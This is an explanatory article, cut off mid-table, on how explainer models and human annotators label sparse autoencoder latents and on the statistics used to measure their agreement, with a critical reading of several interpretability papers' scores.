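# Agreement among explainer models and human annotators on the labels of sparse autoencoder latents

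## Labels for dictionary latents and the ways to measure agreement

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use latents because a single one often responds to something a person can recognise, such as apostrophes, legal terms or mentions of food. A dictionary holds thousands or even millions of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model, the explainer, read passages on which a latent is active and write a short description of what the passages have in common, which becomes the latent's label.

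Latents are labelled by different explainer models and occasionally by people, so a label taken from a catalogue such as Neuronpedia might not match the one another labeller would have written. Labels can agree in several respects, and two labels for the same latent may match in one respect but not in another.

### What a latent is

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and revises that vector layer by layer. Early interpretability researchers examined individual positions in this list, called neurons, but found that most neurons are active in several unrelated contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation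 space. They trained sparse autoencoders to find those directions.

Their autoencoder has one hidden layer. For an activation vector x it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here M is a matrix of learned numbers whose rows f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are the dictionary, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The number cᵢ is the activation of latent i on that token, and a latent with cᵢ = 0 is not active there. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

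‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Training minimizes the squared distance between the original activations x and their reconstruction x̂, plus the sum of the latents' activations weighted by a constant α that the researcher sets. The second term pushes most latents to zero. Dictionaries have since grown much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 are active on a typical token.

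Training a sparse autoencoder gives each latent a direction, and running the autoencoder on a body of text shows where the latent is active. A human annotator or explainer model then writes the label by interpreting this record of activity, so two labellers can label the same latent differently.

### From activating examples to a tested label

The labelling procedure was first used on neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes how a team at OpenAI ran the small model GPT-2 XL over 50,000 pieces of text, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly and had it write an explanation. Another model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to latents. The first five in one of their dictionaries received labels such as "legal terms and court case references",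 and their scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so some early labels were almost useless for predicting activations.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate a later version of the pipeline with a real latent. They ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. In their dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the latents in a layer were never active on this sample and so could not be labeled. For each remaining latent, they picked 40 activating examples of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and wrote the strength of each activation after the passage. They gave these examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with instructions to keep the description short and not to list alternatives. For the latent in their illustration, the passages included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's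 label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention returns and reversals.

Another language model, the scorer, then received the label and new passages. In the illustration, the scorer read five passages and answered 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where a 1 means the passage should activate the latent if the label is right. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200 by the paper's estimate, not including scoring.

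The examples shown to an explainer affect the label it writes. Paulo and colleagues had the same explainer label one latent twice. Given only the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it added buffer zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74. For another latent, the strongest examples produced the better label, which was about food and scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to guessing. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a prompt with five of the strongest passages, five random activating ones, and the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely as the model's next output. Labels from two papers may therefore differ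 because the labellers saw different material.

Three scores recur in this literature.

The simulation score comes from the work on neurons. The scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token of a passage, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 expected by chance.

For the detection score, the scorer receives whole passages and sorts those that activate the latent from those that do not, using only the label. Some papers report the fraction it sorts correctly, and others report the AUC, the probability that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one. Chance is 0.5 for both.

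The fuzzing score tests a label against individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some passages, the researchers have deliberately marked the wrong tokens.

The scores test different things, so a label can do well on one and badly on another, and a claim that labels score equally well is incomplete unless it names the score. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a label describing verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted, but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any passage contains such a verb. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address the latent responds to. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation was 0.75 between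 fuzzing and simulation and 0.44 between detection and simulation.

### Agreement in meaning, in score and in selection

To distinguish the kinds of agreement, suppose a latent is active on the names of months, but only in court judgments. Explainer A labels it "Names of months", and explainer B labels it "Dates in court judgments". A scorer tests each label on 100 activating passages and 100 random web passages.

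With A's label, the scorer accepts all 100 activating passages and wrongly accepts 8 random ones that mention a month, so it gets 192 of 200 right. With B's label, it also gets 192 right. It accepts 94 activating passages, rejecting six that are too short to show that they come from a judgment, and wrongly accepts 2 random ones.

| Label (invented) | Detection, random passages | Detection, passages with months outside the law | Found in a search for legal latents |
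|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Names of months" | 0.96 | 0.50 | no |
| B: "Dates in court judgments" | 0.96 | 0.95 | yes |

The two labels agree in score, at least on the usual test, but not in meaning, since A's label covers a diary entry and B's does not. Agreement in selection means that an analyst selects the same latents whichever labeller she relies on, and it depends on how she chooses. If she keeps every latent with a detection score above 0.9, she keeps this one under either label, but if she searches the catalogue for latents about law, she finds it only with B's labels.

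The third column of the table replaces the random passages with ones that contain a month in a news story or a letter. With A's label, the scorer then accepts every passage and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. Paulo and colleagues note that random passages seldom contain the token in question, so they cannot show whether a latent responds to the token anywhere or only in one setting. Equal scores on random passages are therefore weak evidence that two labels mean the same thing. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the test passages from latents with similar directions.

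Conversely, labels can agree in meaning while their scores differ. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one explainer label the same latents five times, each time from a new random draw of ten strongly activating passages. The five labels for latent 2208 were almost identical in wording, and each had a detection score of 0.650, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben et al. attribute this range to the passages used for scoring, because the labels had hardly changed.

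To measure agreement when latents are selected by score, van der Ben and colleagues use Jaccard lift, the overlap between two lists of top-scoring latents divided by the overlap expected by chance. Even when labellers agree, labels can be unhelpful to an analyst if many latents share the same one. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) measures how much a label narrows down which latent it belongs to.

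### Measures for categories and for scores

When labellers choose from a fixed list, percent agreement is the obvious measure: the number of latents on which they chose the same category, divided by the number of latents. Its weakness is that two raters who both favour one category will often coincide without having looked at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement to expect if each rater kept his or her own overall proportions but assigned the categories at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would make them.

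Take an invented example. Two raters judge whether each of 100 latents is interpretable, that is, whether it has any describable pattern.

| | Rater 2: interpretable | Rater 2: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: interpretable | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: not | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 latents (85 interpretable and 5 not), so p = 0.90. Each rater calls 90% of the latents interpretable, so by chance both would say "interpretable" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and "not" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes e = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Most of the 90% agreement comes from both raters finding most latents interpretable. They agreed on only 5 of the 15 latents that at least one of them called not interpretable.

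In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently sorted 40 latents into three categories of relation (Equivalent, Shift and Break). They agreed on 70.0% of the latents, well below the invented pair's rate, but their kappa was higher, at 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.29, which left them much more room to disagree than the invented pair had. The same two researchers also rated the plausibility of each interpretation on a five-point scale. The paper measures agreement on these ratings with a weighted kappa, which penalises a three-point gap far more than a one-point gap, and reports a value of 0.841.

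Raw match rates are common in papers that justify using a language model as judge, and they deserve the same suspicion. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the labelling and judging of 30 latents, making 450 activation predictions each. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the scores from human and machine judgments was 0.74. Both figures can be right, because if each annotator covered all 30 latents, a score rests on about 15 predictions, and one or two different predictions can change it noticeably. *C²R* concludes from these numbers that the model can stand in for people. That seems fair for averages over many latents, but a correlation of 0.74 leaves considerable room for person and model to rank individual latents differently.

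Scores are continuous, so kappa does not fit them, and the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Imagine that several explainers label each of several hundred latents and that a scorer gives every label a detection score. The scores vary for two reasons. Some latents are easier to describe than others, and the score of a single latent changes with the explainer. The ICC is the share of the total that comes from the latents:

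ICC = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

V(between) is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and V(within) is the variance among the scores of one latent. Van der Ben and colleagues treat ICC values of 0.75 and above as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and lower values as poor, but warn that the thresholds depend on the use. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the forms of the ICC they use also fall when one explainer's scores are uniformly lower than another's.

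In an invented example, a between-latent variance of 0.03 and a within-latent variance of 0.01 give an ICC of 0.75. If the latents were more uniform, with a between-latent variance of 0.005, and the explainers differed exactly as much as before, the ICC would drop to 0.33. The drop comes entirely from the smaller differences between latents, much as uneven category frequencies lower kappa. An ICC therefore depends on the set of latents as well as the pair of labellers, and a value from one dictionary does not carry over to another.

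### Comparing labels written in free text

Percent agreement and kappa need a list of categories, which free-text labels don't have. Exact matching is useless because two explainers will almost never write the same sentence, and the differences that matter come in degrees. For example, one label may be a narrower version of another, or have two parts where the other has one. Even a single label can be read in more than one way. Atkinson and Feucht relay a criticism from Huang and colleagues that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague, and that a programming language might be a better medium than English.

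One way out is to return to categories, by having a person or a model read both labels and decide whether they mean the same. That brings in another rater, with an agreement problem of its own. *DECODE* (2026) instead splits each label into phrases, groups the similar ones across explainers and computes an explainer consensus score from the groups. The cheapest option is to compare whole labels with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two labels u and v is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

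cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

BERTScore pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using contextual embeddings, and averages the similarities. Van der Ben and colleagues compute both BERTScore and cosine similarity, using the model E5-small-v2 for the latter.

Whether a cosine of 0.84 indicates strong agreement depends on the scores the same model gives unrelated texts, and E5 models give them high scores. The Hugging Face model card *E5-small-v2* gives the usual range as about 0.7 to 1.0 and describes this as expected behaviour. GiliGold, a user of another E5 model, posted examples in the discussion thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*. A sentence about record company profits and one about a woman painting on canvas scored 0.75, "glass" and "smelly" scored 0.84, and "beautiful" and "wound" scored 0.85. In another thread, *Embeddings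 and Cosine Similarity*, the developer attributes the effect to the training temperature, which is 0.01 for E5, while a common default is 0.05. A low temperature compresses the similarities into a narrow range while preserving, or improving, their order.

These numbers make van der Ben and colleagues' claim that labels stay similar when the text corpus changes much less secure. On Pythia-160M, paraphrases of one label had a mean cosine of 0.942, while labels that the explainer wrote for the same latent from four different corpora had a mean of 0.840. On the larger model Apertus-8B, the latter mean was 0.824. Van der Ben and colleagues describe similarity as high in all conditions, but "glass" and "smelly" also get 0.84 from the sister model, and the paper gives no figure for labels of different latents. The forum examples are single words and short sentences, so they don't give an exact baseline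 for unrelated labels. Labels also share a style ("words related to…", "references to…"), which may well push the similarity of unrelated pairs higher still. The result for latent 2208 still holds, because its cosine of 0.964 is above even the mean for paraphrases.

Cosine similarity between labels can be corrected for its floor with a formula of the same form as kappa, (s − f) / (1 − f), where s is the mean similarity between two labellers' labels for the same latent and f, the floor, is the mean similarity between labels of different latents. If the floor were 0.80, a cosine of 0.94 would become 0.70 and a cosine of 0.84 would become 0.20. An analyst can also use only the order of the similarities, which according to the model card is the part that carries information, by checking whether each label from explainer A is closer to B's label for the same latent than to any of B's labels for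 other latents.

Even with a floor, similarity only loosely tracks agreement in meaning. An embedding will usually place "Names of months" and "Names of months in court judgments" close together because they overlap in wording and topic, but the second label covers far fewer passages.

### Reliability and validity

All of these measures assess reliability, which is whether a repetition gives the same result, rather than validity, which is whether the result is right. Van der Ben and colleagues say they study only reliability and regard it as a precondition for validity, because scores that change with every draw of passages cannot be a sound measure of anything. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since two labellers can agree perfectly on a wrong label.

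Explainers can agree on a wrong label, most likely because they see the same evidence. For example, a latent may be active on names of months only in court judgments, while the excerpts are too short to show the legal setting. Explainers A and B both write "Names of months". Their labels have the same meaning and the same detection score of 0.96, and an analyst would select the same latents with either. Both labels are wrong about when the latent is active, and a third explainer given the same excerpts would make the same mistake. Explainers that learned from similar text may also describe things in similar ways, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent explainers.

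Labellers who see only the text that activates a latent could agree on a description of that text and still miss what the latent does. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple pattern except that such words are likely to come next, and its detection score is 0.6.

Disagreement is also ambiguous. If a latent is active in two unrelated settings, one explainer may describe the first and another the second. Both labels are then correct but incomplete, and the low agreement comes from the latent rather than from carelessness by either labeller.

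The scores give some protection against shared error because the scorer checks the label against real activations, but only for the kind of text tested. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) argues that existing evaluations check a label on the same sort of input that produced it, so they don't show whether it still holds when the same content appears in another language or script. For example, every explainer could label a latent "expressions of gratitude" and every scorer could rate that label highly on English text, even if the latent does not activate on thanks in Serbian.

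## Early comparisons of explainers with a human labeller

Researchers were comparing machine-written descriptions with human ones before they had large dictionaries to label. In most of these early comparisons, a person and a model each described some units, a scorer tested the descriptions, and the researchers compared the average scores. None of these comparisons checked whether the person's and the model's descriptions of the same unit meant the same thing.

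### People and GPT-4 on neurons, 2023

The first large comparison used neurons rather than dictionary latents. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran the OpenAI labelling procedure described earlier on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the explanations mainly by simulation. They also collected human explanations, first from researchers in small trials and then from contractors, who both wrote and evaluated explanations.

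OpenAI reported that the average score rose as the explainer model became more capable, but that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. Atkinson and Feucht describe the gain from larger explainers as slow. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later analysis of the same data, gives an average score of 0.15 for the model explanations and describes the human scores as low too. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

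In that later analysis, GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, naming a general category where a narrower one would have fitted the passages. The contractors may have scored higher by being more specific, which would mean that their explanations differed from GPT-4's in a consistent direction. This is a guess, since other improvements in the descriptions could also have raised their average.

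Bills and colleagues worried that an explanation could score well while explaining nothing to people, if it let another model predict a neuron's activity through a cue that human readers would not understand. They therefore checked whether people prefer the explanations that score higher, and according to Atkinson and Feucht they do. This makes the score a reasonable rough guide to what people consider a good explanation. It is little evidence of whether people would have written the same explanation, because a reader can prefer one of two descriptions and still have written a different one.

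It is unclear how much of the human labeller's lead would hold for latents, because neurons are hard to describe. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched the same layer for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well, and the average rose to 0.718. The search optimized the directions for this score, so the second figure overstates how well the method works, but switching from neurons to directions clearly changed the score much more than switching explainers did.

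Huang and colleagues, whose criticism of vague explanations came up earlier, also doubted the simulation score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), they read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that refer to a concept and on no others. They tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations this way and found a mean F1 of 0.56. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the explanation predicts, and it equals 1 only if both are perfect. A high simulation score therefore did not guarantee an accurate explanation, so higher scores for human explanations do not necessarily mean that those explanations are more accurate.

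In two other comparisons that Atkinson and Feucht summarise, the machine labels did better. In 2023 Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues published a method for labelling any unit that responds to text. They applied it to features of the language model BERT that earlier researchers had found by dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. The machine labels outscored human ones. To score a label, the researchers had a helper model write new passages to fit it, then measured how strongly the unit responded to them. However, the helper model had also written the machine labels, and it may well have written better passages from its own phrasing than from a person's. In the other comparison, from 2024, an agent built on GPT-4V described artificial units in a vision system, for which the researchers already knew the correct descriptions. Human judges marginally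 preferred its descriptions to those of people who had the same tools.

Human labellers did better than a model on GPT-2 neurons, worse on BERT features, and about the same on artificial vision units. The comparisons used different units, explainers and scoring, so it is impossible to say why the results differed.

### EleutherAI's study of July 2024

In July 2024, Caden Juang, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. These price differences made it worth measuring how much worse a cheaper explainer's labels are.

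Paulo and colleagues used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on GPT-2. Models of several sizes labelled 350 latents, and Paulo labelled 35 by hand. Llama 3 70B was the default scorer. For the detection test, the team drew 50 activating passages per latent, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and added 20 random passages on which the latent was inactive. The scorer saw the passages in shuffled groups of five. The fuzzing test also used 70 passages per latent, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with the wrong ones marked.

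Because 50 and 20 are unequal, the team used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of the 50 accepted + share of the 20 rejected)

A scorer that accepts everything would get 50 of 70 passages right, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. Each activating passage that the scorer misses lowers balanced accuracy by 0.01, while each random passage that it wrongly accepts lowers it by 0.025. Three such acceptances lower a latent's score by 0.075, which is more than most of the differences between explainers reported below. To establish a floor, the team gave the scorer random labels.

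As the team expected, better models wrote higher-scoring labels. Labels from open models scored somewhat lower than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also listed as a key finding that "Explanations found by LLMs are similar to explanations found by humans."

That claim is only about average scores, and it is weak even for those, because the human average covers only 35 latents. The team notes that the human error bars are wider for this reason. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, about what the spread of scores in Paulo and colleagues' later paper implies, the 95% interval is roughly ±0.016 around an average of 350 latents and ±0.05 around an average of 35. A person could be 0.05 better or worse than a model, and a sample of 35 would often fail to show it.

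The comparison is more precise if Paulo labelled latents that the models also labelled, because some latents are easy to describe and others nearly impossible, and a shared set cancels out that difference. The EleutherAI team does not say whether his 35 latents are among the models' 350. If they are separate, the uncertainty in the difference between person and model is about ±0.052 under the same assumption. If they are shared and the two sets of scores correlate at, for example, 0.75, it falls to about ±0.035. The next section covers a 2026 comparison of two explainers that used the same examples for both.

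Paulo may also not be typical of human labellers. He ran the study's experiments on writing and scoring labels, so he knew exactly how the scorer would test his own. Someone who uses latents to study a model's behaviour and has never thought about fuzzing might write quite different labels. The team cautions that people don't always write labels with detection and fuzzing in mind, and that labels people find good might need other measures.

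Even if model and human labels had exactly the same average score, the labels might not match. Two labels with equal scores can differ more than the two month labels in the earlier example. The EleutherAI team describes a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 25 of its 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and the other 25 contain "won't stop". A model labels the latent "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", and a person labels it "the word 'stop' after 'won't'". With either label, the scorer accepts 25 of the 50 activating passages and rejects all 20 random ones, so both labels have a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. Yet no activating passage fits both labels. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad but would score close to 1, for the same reason that "Names of months" did well on random passages.

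The team's own experiments suggest that overly broad labels were common. When they replaced the random passages with strongly activating passages from the ten latents with the most similar directions, balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. This drop probably overstates the problem, since similar latents are often active on the same passages and the team had not removed the overlaps. In another test, they asked a model to write ten passages that fit each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels the passages failed to activate the latent. The model may have written poor passages, but the team also suspected that some labels left out an essential part of the context. Given these results, two labels could easily have the same score of 0.8 on random passages and differ in what they cover.

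When the team inspected individual latents, they also found that the fuzzing scorer was very bad at spotting passages with the wrong tokens marked, even though they had chosen those tokens at random. A fuzzing score in this study therefore depends mostly on whether the scorer recognises correct markings, which is easier with a broad label.

### Explainer size in the 2025 paper

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B in their 2025 paper, with more latents and more scores. Their standard test set had over 500 latents, but the human labels and the simulation scores each cover only 100. The embedding score, which they added, uses a small embedding model to rank passages by similarity to the label, and a score of 0.5 is again chance level. The table gives the median scores for each kind of labeller.

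| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer raises each score by 0.03 to 0.06. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude raises the embedding score by 0.03 and changes the other three by only 0.01, up or down. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a better explainer tends to level off. They add that Claude's labels might have been better with a prompt tuned for Claude, since they developed their prompt around Llama. All of these explainers date from 2024, so it is an open question whether the benefit also levels off for today's much stronger models.

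Paulo and colleagues describe the labels by Claude and Llama 70B as similar to human ones. This is fair for fuzzing and detection, although a median over 100 latents is uncertain by about ±0.04, which is as large as the gap in detection between the human labels and those of Llama 8B. It isn't fair for simulation, where human labels lead Claude's by 0.06, while Claude's lead those of Llama 8B, the weakest explainer, by only 0.04. Two years earlier, Bills and colleagues had also found that people scored higher than the best model on simulation when labelling neurons. Simulation depends on the exact tokens, which people may be better at identifying.

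The human labeller's lead on simulation may be firmer than the sample of 100 suggests. Paulo and colleagues report the middle half of each labeller's scores, which for Llama 70B runs from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing but only from 0.28 to 0.32 on simulation. Scores for individual latents can hardly be that uniform, since the same paper contains simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. The simulation ranges look more like confidence intervals for the median. If so, the human range of 0.32 to 0.39 and Claude's range of 0.28 to 0.32 barely overlap.

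Another experiment in the paper shows that two sets of labels can have similar median scores even when their wording differs. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 70B label the same latents first from only the strongest activating examples, then from examples across the whole activation range. They describe the two sets of labels as significantly different, yet the medians were 0.73 and 0.77 on fuzzing and 0.72 and 0.74 on detection. The medians can stay this close because the broader sample helps with some latents, such as the one about buffers, and hurts with others, such as the one about food, so large differences on single latents partly cancel out in the median.

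If one explainer can write noticeably different labels whose median detection scores differ by only 0.02, a difference of 0.01 between Llama 70B and Claude is no evidence either way about whether they wrote the same labels. The scores vary far more between latents than between explainers (the middle half of Llama 70B's detection scores runs from 0.63 to 0.85). This would be expected if both explainers found the same latents easy and the same ones hard, but the same medians and ranges could arise if each explainer did well on a different set of latents. Comparing the two explainers' scores on each latent would distinguish these possibilities.

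### The same label under different scorers

A label's score also depends on the scorer. The EleutherAI team found in 2024 that detection and fuzzing scores for the same label both change with the size of the scoring model. Paulo and colleagues measured this effect by having three models score one set of labels.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
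| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Paulo and colleagues summarise this as larger models achieving higher scores, which holds from Llama 8B to Llama 70B. From Llama 70B to Claude, fuzzing scores stay level, detection scores fall slightly, and only scores on simulation, the hardest of the three tasks for a scorer, keep rising. Bills and colleagues had seen a related effect with neurons: larger models produced better simulations, but human evaluators still judged them worse than human simulations. A low simulation score may therefore be partly due to the scorer rather than the label.

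The first row of this table needs caution. Its fuzzing and detection scores, and the ranges around them (0.60 to 0.81 and 0.59 to 0.81), are identical to those for Llama 8B as an explainer in the previous table. Writing labels and scoring labels written by others are different experiments, so all six numbers are unlikely to match to two decimals by chance. One row may be a copy of the other, or both may come from a run in which Llama 8B did both jobs. In the second case, neither table isolates the effect it is supposed to show on these two scores. The simulation scores don't have this problem, since their ranges differ.

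With the labels unchanged, replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the scorer raises the median simulation score by 0.04. Replacing Llama 8B with Claude as the explainer raises it by the same amount. If one study's labels have a simulation score 0.04 higher than another's, the difference therefore cannot be credited to the explainer unless both studies used the same scorer.

A uniform shift like this would be easy to correct. The EleutherAI team found that scores from scorers of different sizes correlate, and suggested fitting a calibration curve to translate one scorer's results into another's. The shift would hardly affect an analyst who ranks latents and takes the top 500, but it would change the selection of one who uses a fixed cutoff. For the same labels, a minimum fuzzing score of 0.76 keeps half of the latents with Llama 70B as the scorer. With Llama 8B, if its row is right, it keeps between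 a quarter and a half, because the median is 0.70 and the upper quartile 0.81.

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the simulator probably did not shift every latent's simulation score by the same amount. Paulo and colleagues ranked 100 latents by simulation score, once with each simulator, and compared these rankings with the rankings by other scores. With Claude, the rank correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the one with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Adding a constant to every simulation score would have left both correlations unchanged, so the change of simulator must have reordered some of the latents.

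## Two explainers shown the same examples

Van der Ben and colleagues collected scores latent by latent, which can show whether two explainers do well on the same latents, as average scores cannot. Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled the same latents from the same ten passages, and one scorer tested both sets of labels. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much a label's score depends on arbitrary choices in the procedure, and the explainer was one of several choices they varied. Their results are still relevant to all three kinds of agreement.

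### The design

The latents came from two language models. Pythia-160M is a very small research model, and its dictionary has 16,384 latents. Apertus-8B is a Swiss multilingual model fifty times as large, and the team trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents for it. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile, a mixed collection of English text and code, and for each kept about 250 random latents that were clearly active somewhere in those passages. For Apertus, they had to sample 2,000 latents to find that many.

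For each latent, both explainers received the ten passages with the strongest activations, with the active tokens highlighted. The team prompted each explainer to describe the pattern common to all the examples in one or two sentences, and to say so if the pattern was unclear. The team picked two small, inexpensive models of similar capability and expected little difference between them. Gemini Flash scored all the labels, including its own.

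Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the team used a score called purity. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label (not at all, partly or clearly), and passages rated "partly" are excluded. Purity is high if the latent is most active on the passages that clearly express the label.

The team then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | What varied | Labels | Test passages |
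|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini | new | same |
| Paraphrase | the original label and three rewordings by Gemini Flash | reworded | same |
| Draw | five random draws of ten passages from the 100 strongest | new | new |
| Corpus | the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code | new | new |
| Architecture | three ways of training the dictionary | different latents | different latents |

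The last column matters for interpreting the results because changing the explainer doesn't change the test, while drawing new examples changes both the label and the test. If a score changes between draws, the new label or the new test may be the cause.

### How alike the labels are

The team compared labels by the cosine similarity of their E5 embeddings and by BERTScore, averaging over all pairs of labels for the same latent.

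| Change | Cosine, Pythia | Cosine, Apertus | BERTScore, Pythia | BERTScore, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.841 |
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.832 |

In all four columns, two explainers that read the same passages wrote labels that were less alike than those one explainer wrote from different passages. On Pythia, the gap in cosine similarity is 0.039, about one standard deviation of the similarities across latents. With more than 200 latents on each side, this gap is far too large to be sampling error.

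Some of this gap may be style, since each explainer has its own habits of phrasing. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tended to write longer labels than Gemini Flash. Because length might distort the comparison, the team reran it with both explainers limited to ten words. The shorter labels had lower simulation and detection scores on Apertus and nearly unchanged scores on Pythia. The drop in detection is doubtful, because according to the caption to these results, the limit had hardly any effect on detection. The team reported only mean scores for this run, and not the cosine between the shortened labels, which would have shown whether the two explainers still differed under the word limit.

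The paper gives no cosine for unrelated labels against which to judge a score of 0.85, but two examples from its corpus experiment help to guess one. Latent 4081 of Apertus got four labels, one per corpus, about headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly code. The team says that they "share no obvious common concept", yet their mean cosine is 0.814. The four labels for latent 63699 were about headings, physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements and assembly code. They look just as unrelated, and their mean cosine is 0.836. By comparison, the two explainers' labels for the same Apertus latent have a mean cosine of 0.841.

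With estimated floors of 0.814 and 0.836, the correction formula given earlier turns the Apertus cosines into 0.03 to 0.15 for two explainers, 0.26 to 0.34 for two draws and 0.69 to 0.73 for paraphrases. These floors are unreliable because they come from two hand-picked latents, and the true floor could be lower. Still, the developer of the E5 models also suggested a downward correction. In the thread GiliGold started about a related model, the developer advised a user to subtract 0.85 from every cosine and stretch the result so that scores spread out around zero. The explainer pairs, at 0.853 and 0.841, would then score close to zero, in the middle of the rescaled range.

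BERTScore has a published correction of the same kind, in which the software rescales scores against a baseline, the score of sentence pairs with little in common, according to the teaching site Hyperskill. In the sample output in the software's documentation, GitHub's *bert score*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling. This implies a baseline of about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the model that van der Ben and colleagues used. With that baseline, labels by the two explainers score 0.10 on Pythia and 0.06 on Apertus, labels from two draws score about 0.25 and 0.19, and paraphrases score 0.55.

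The average similarity between the two explainers' labels is therefore close to what unrelated text would produce. This doesn't show that the explainers usually disagreed, because the average could combine many latents whose labels match with others whose labels don't, and embedding similarity can fall because of differences in length and phrasing that a reader would ignore. The printed examples all come from the corpus and draw experiments, so readers can't compare Gemini Flash's label with GPT-4o-mini's for any latent.

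### How alike the scores are

The intraclass correlations for the explainer experiment follow, with 95% confidence intervals, beside those for draws and paraphrases.

| Score | Model | Two explainers | Five draws | Paraphrases |
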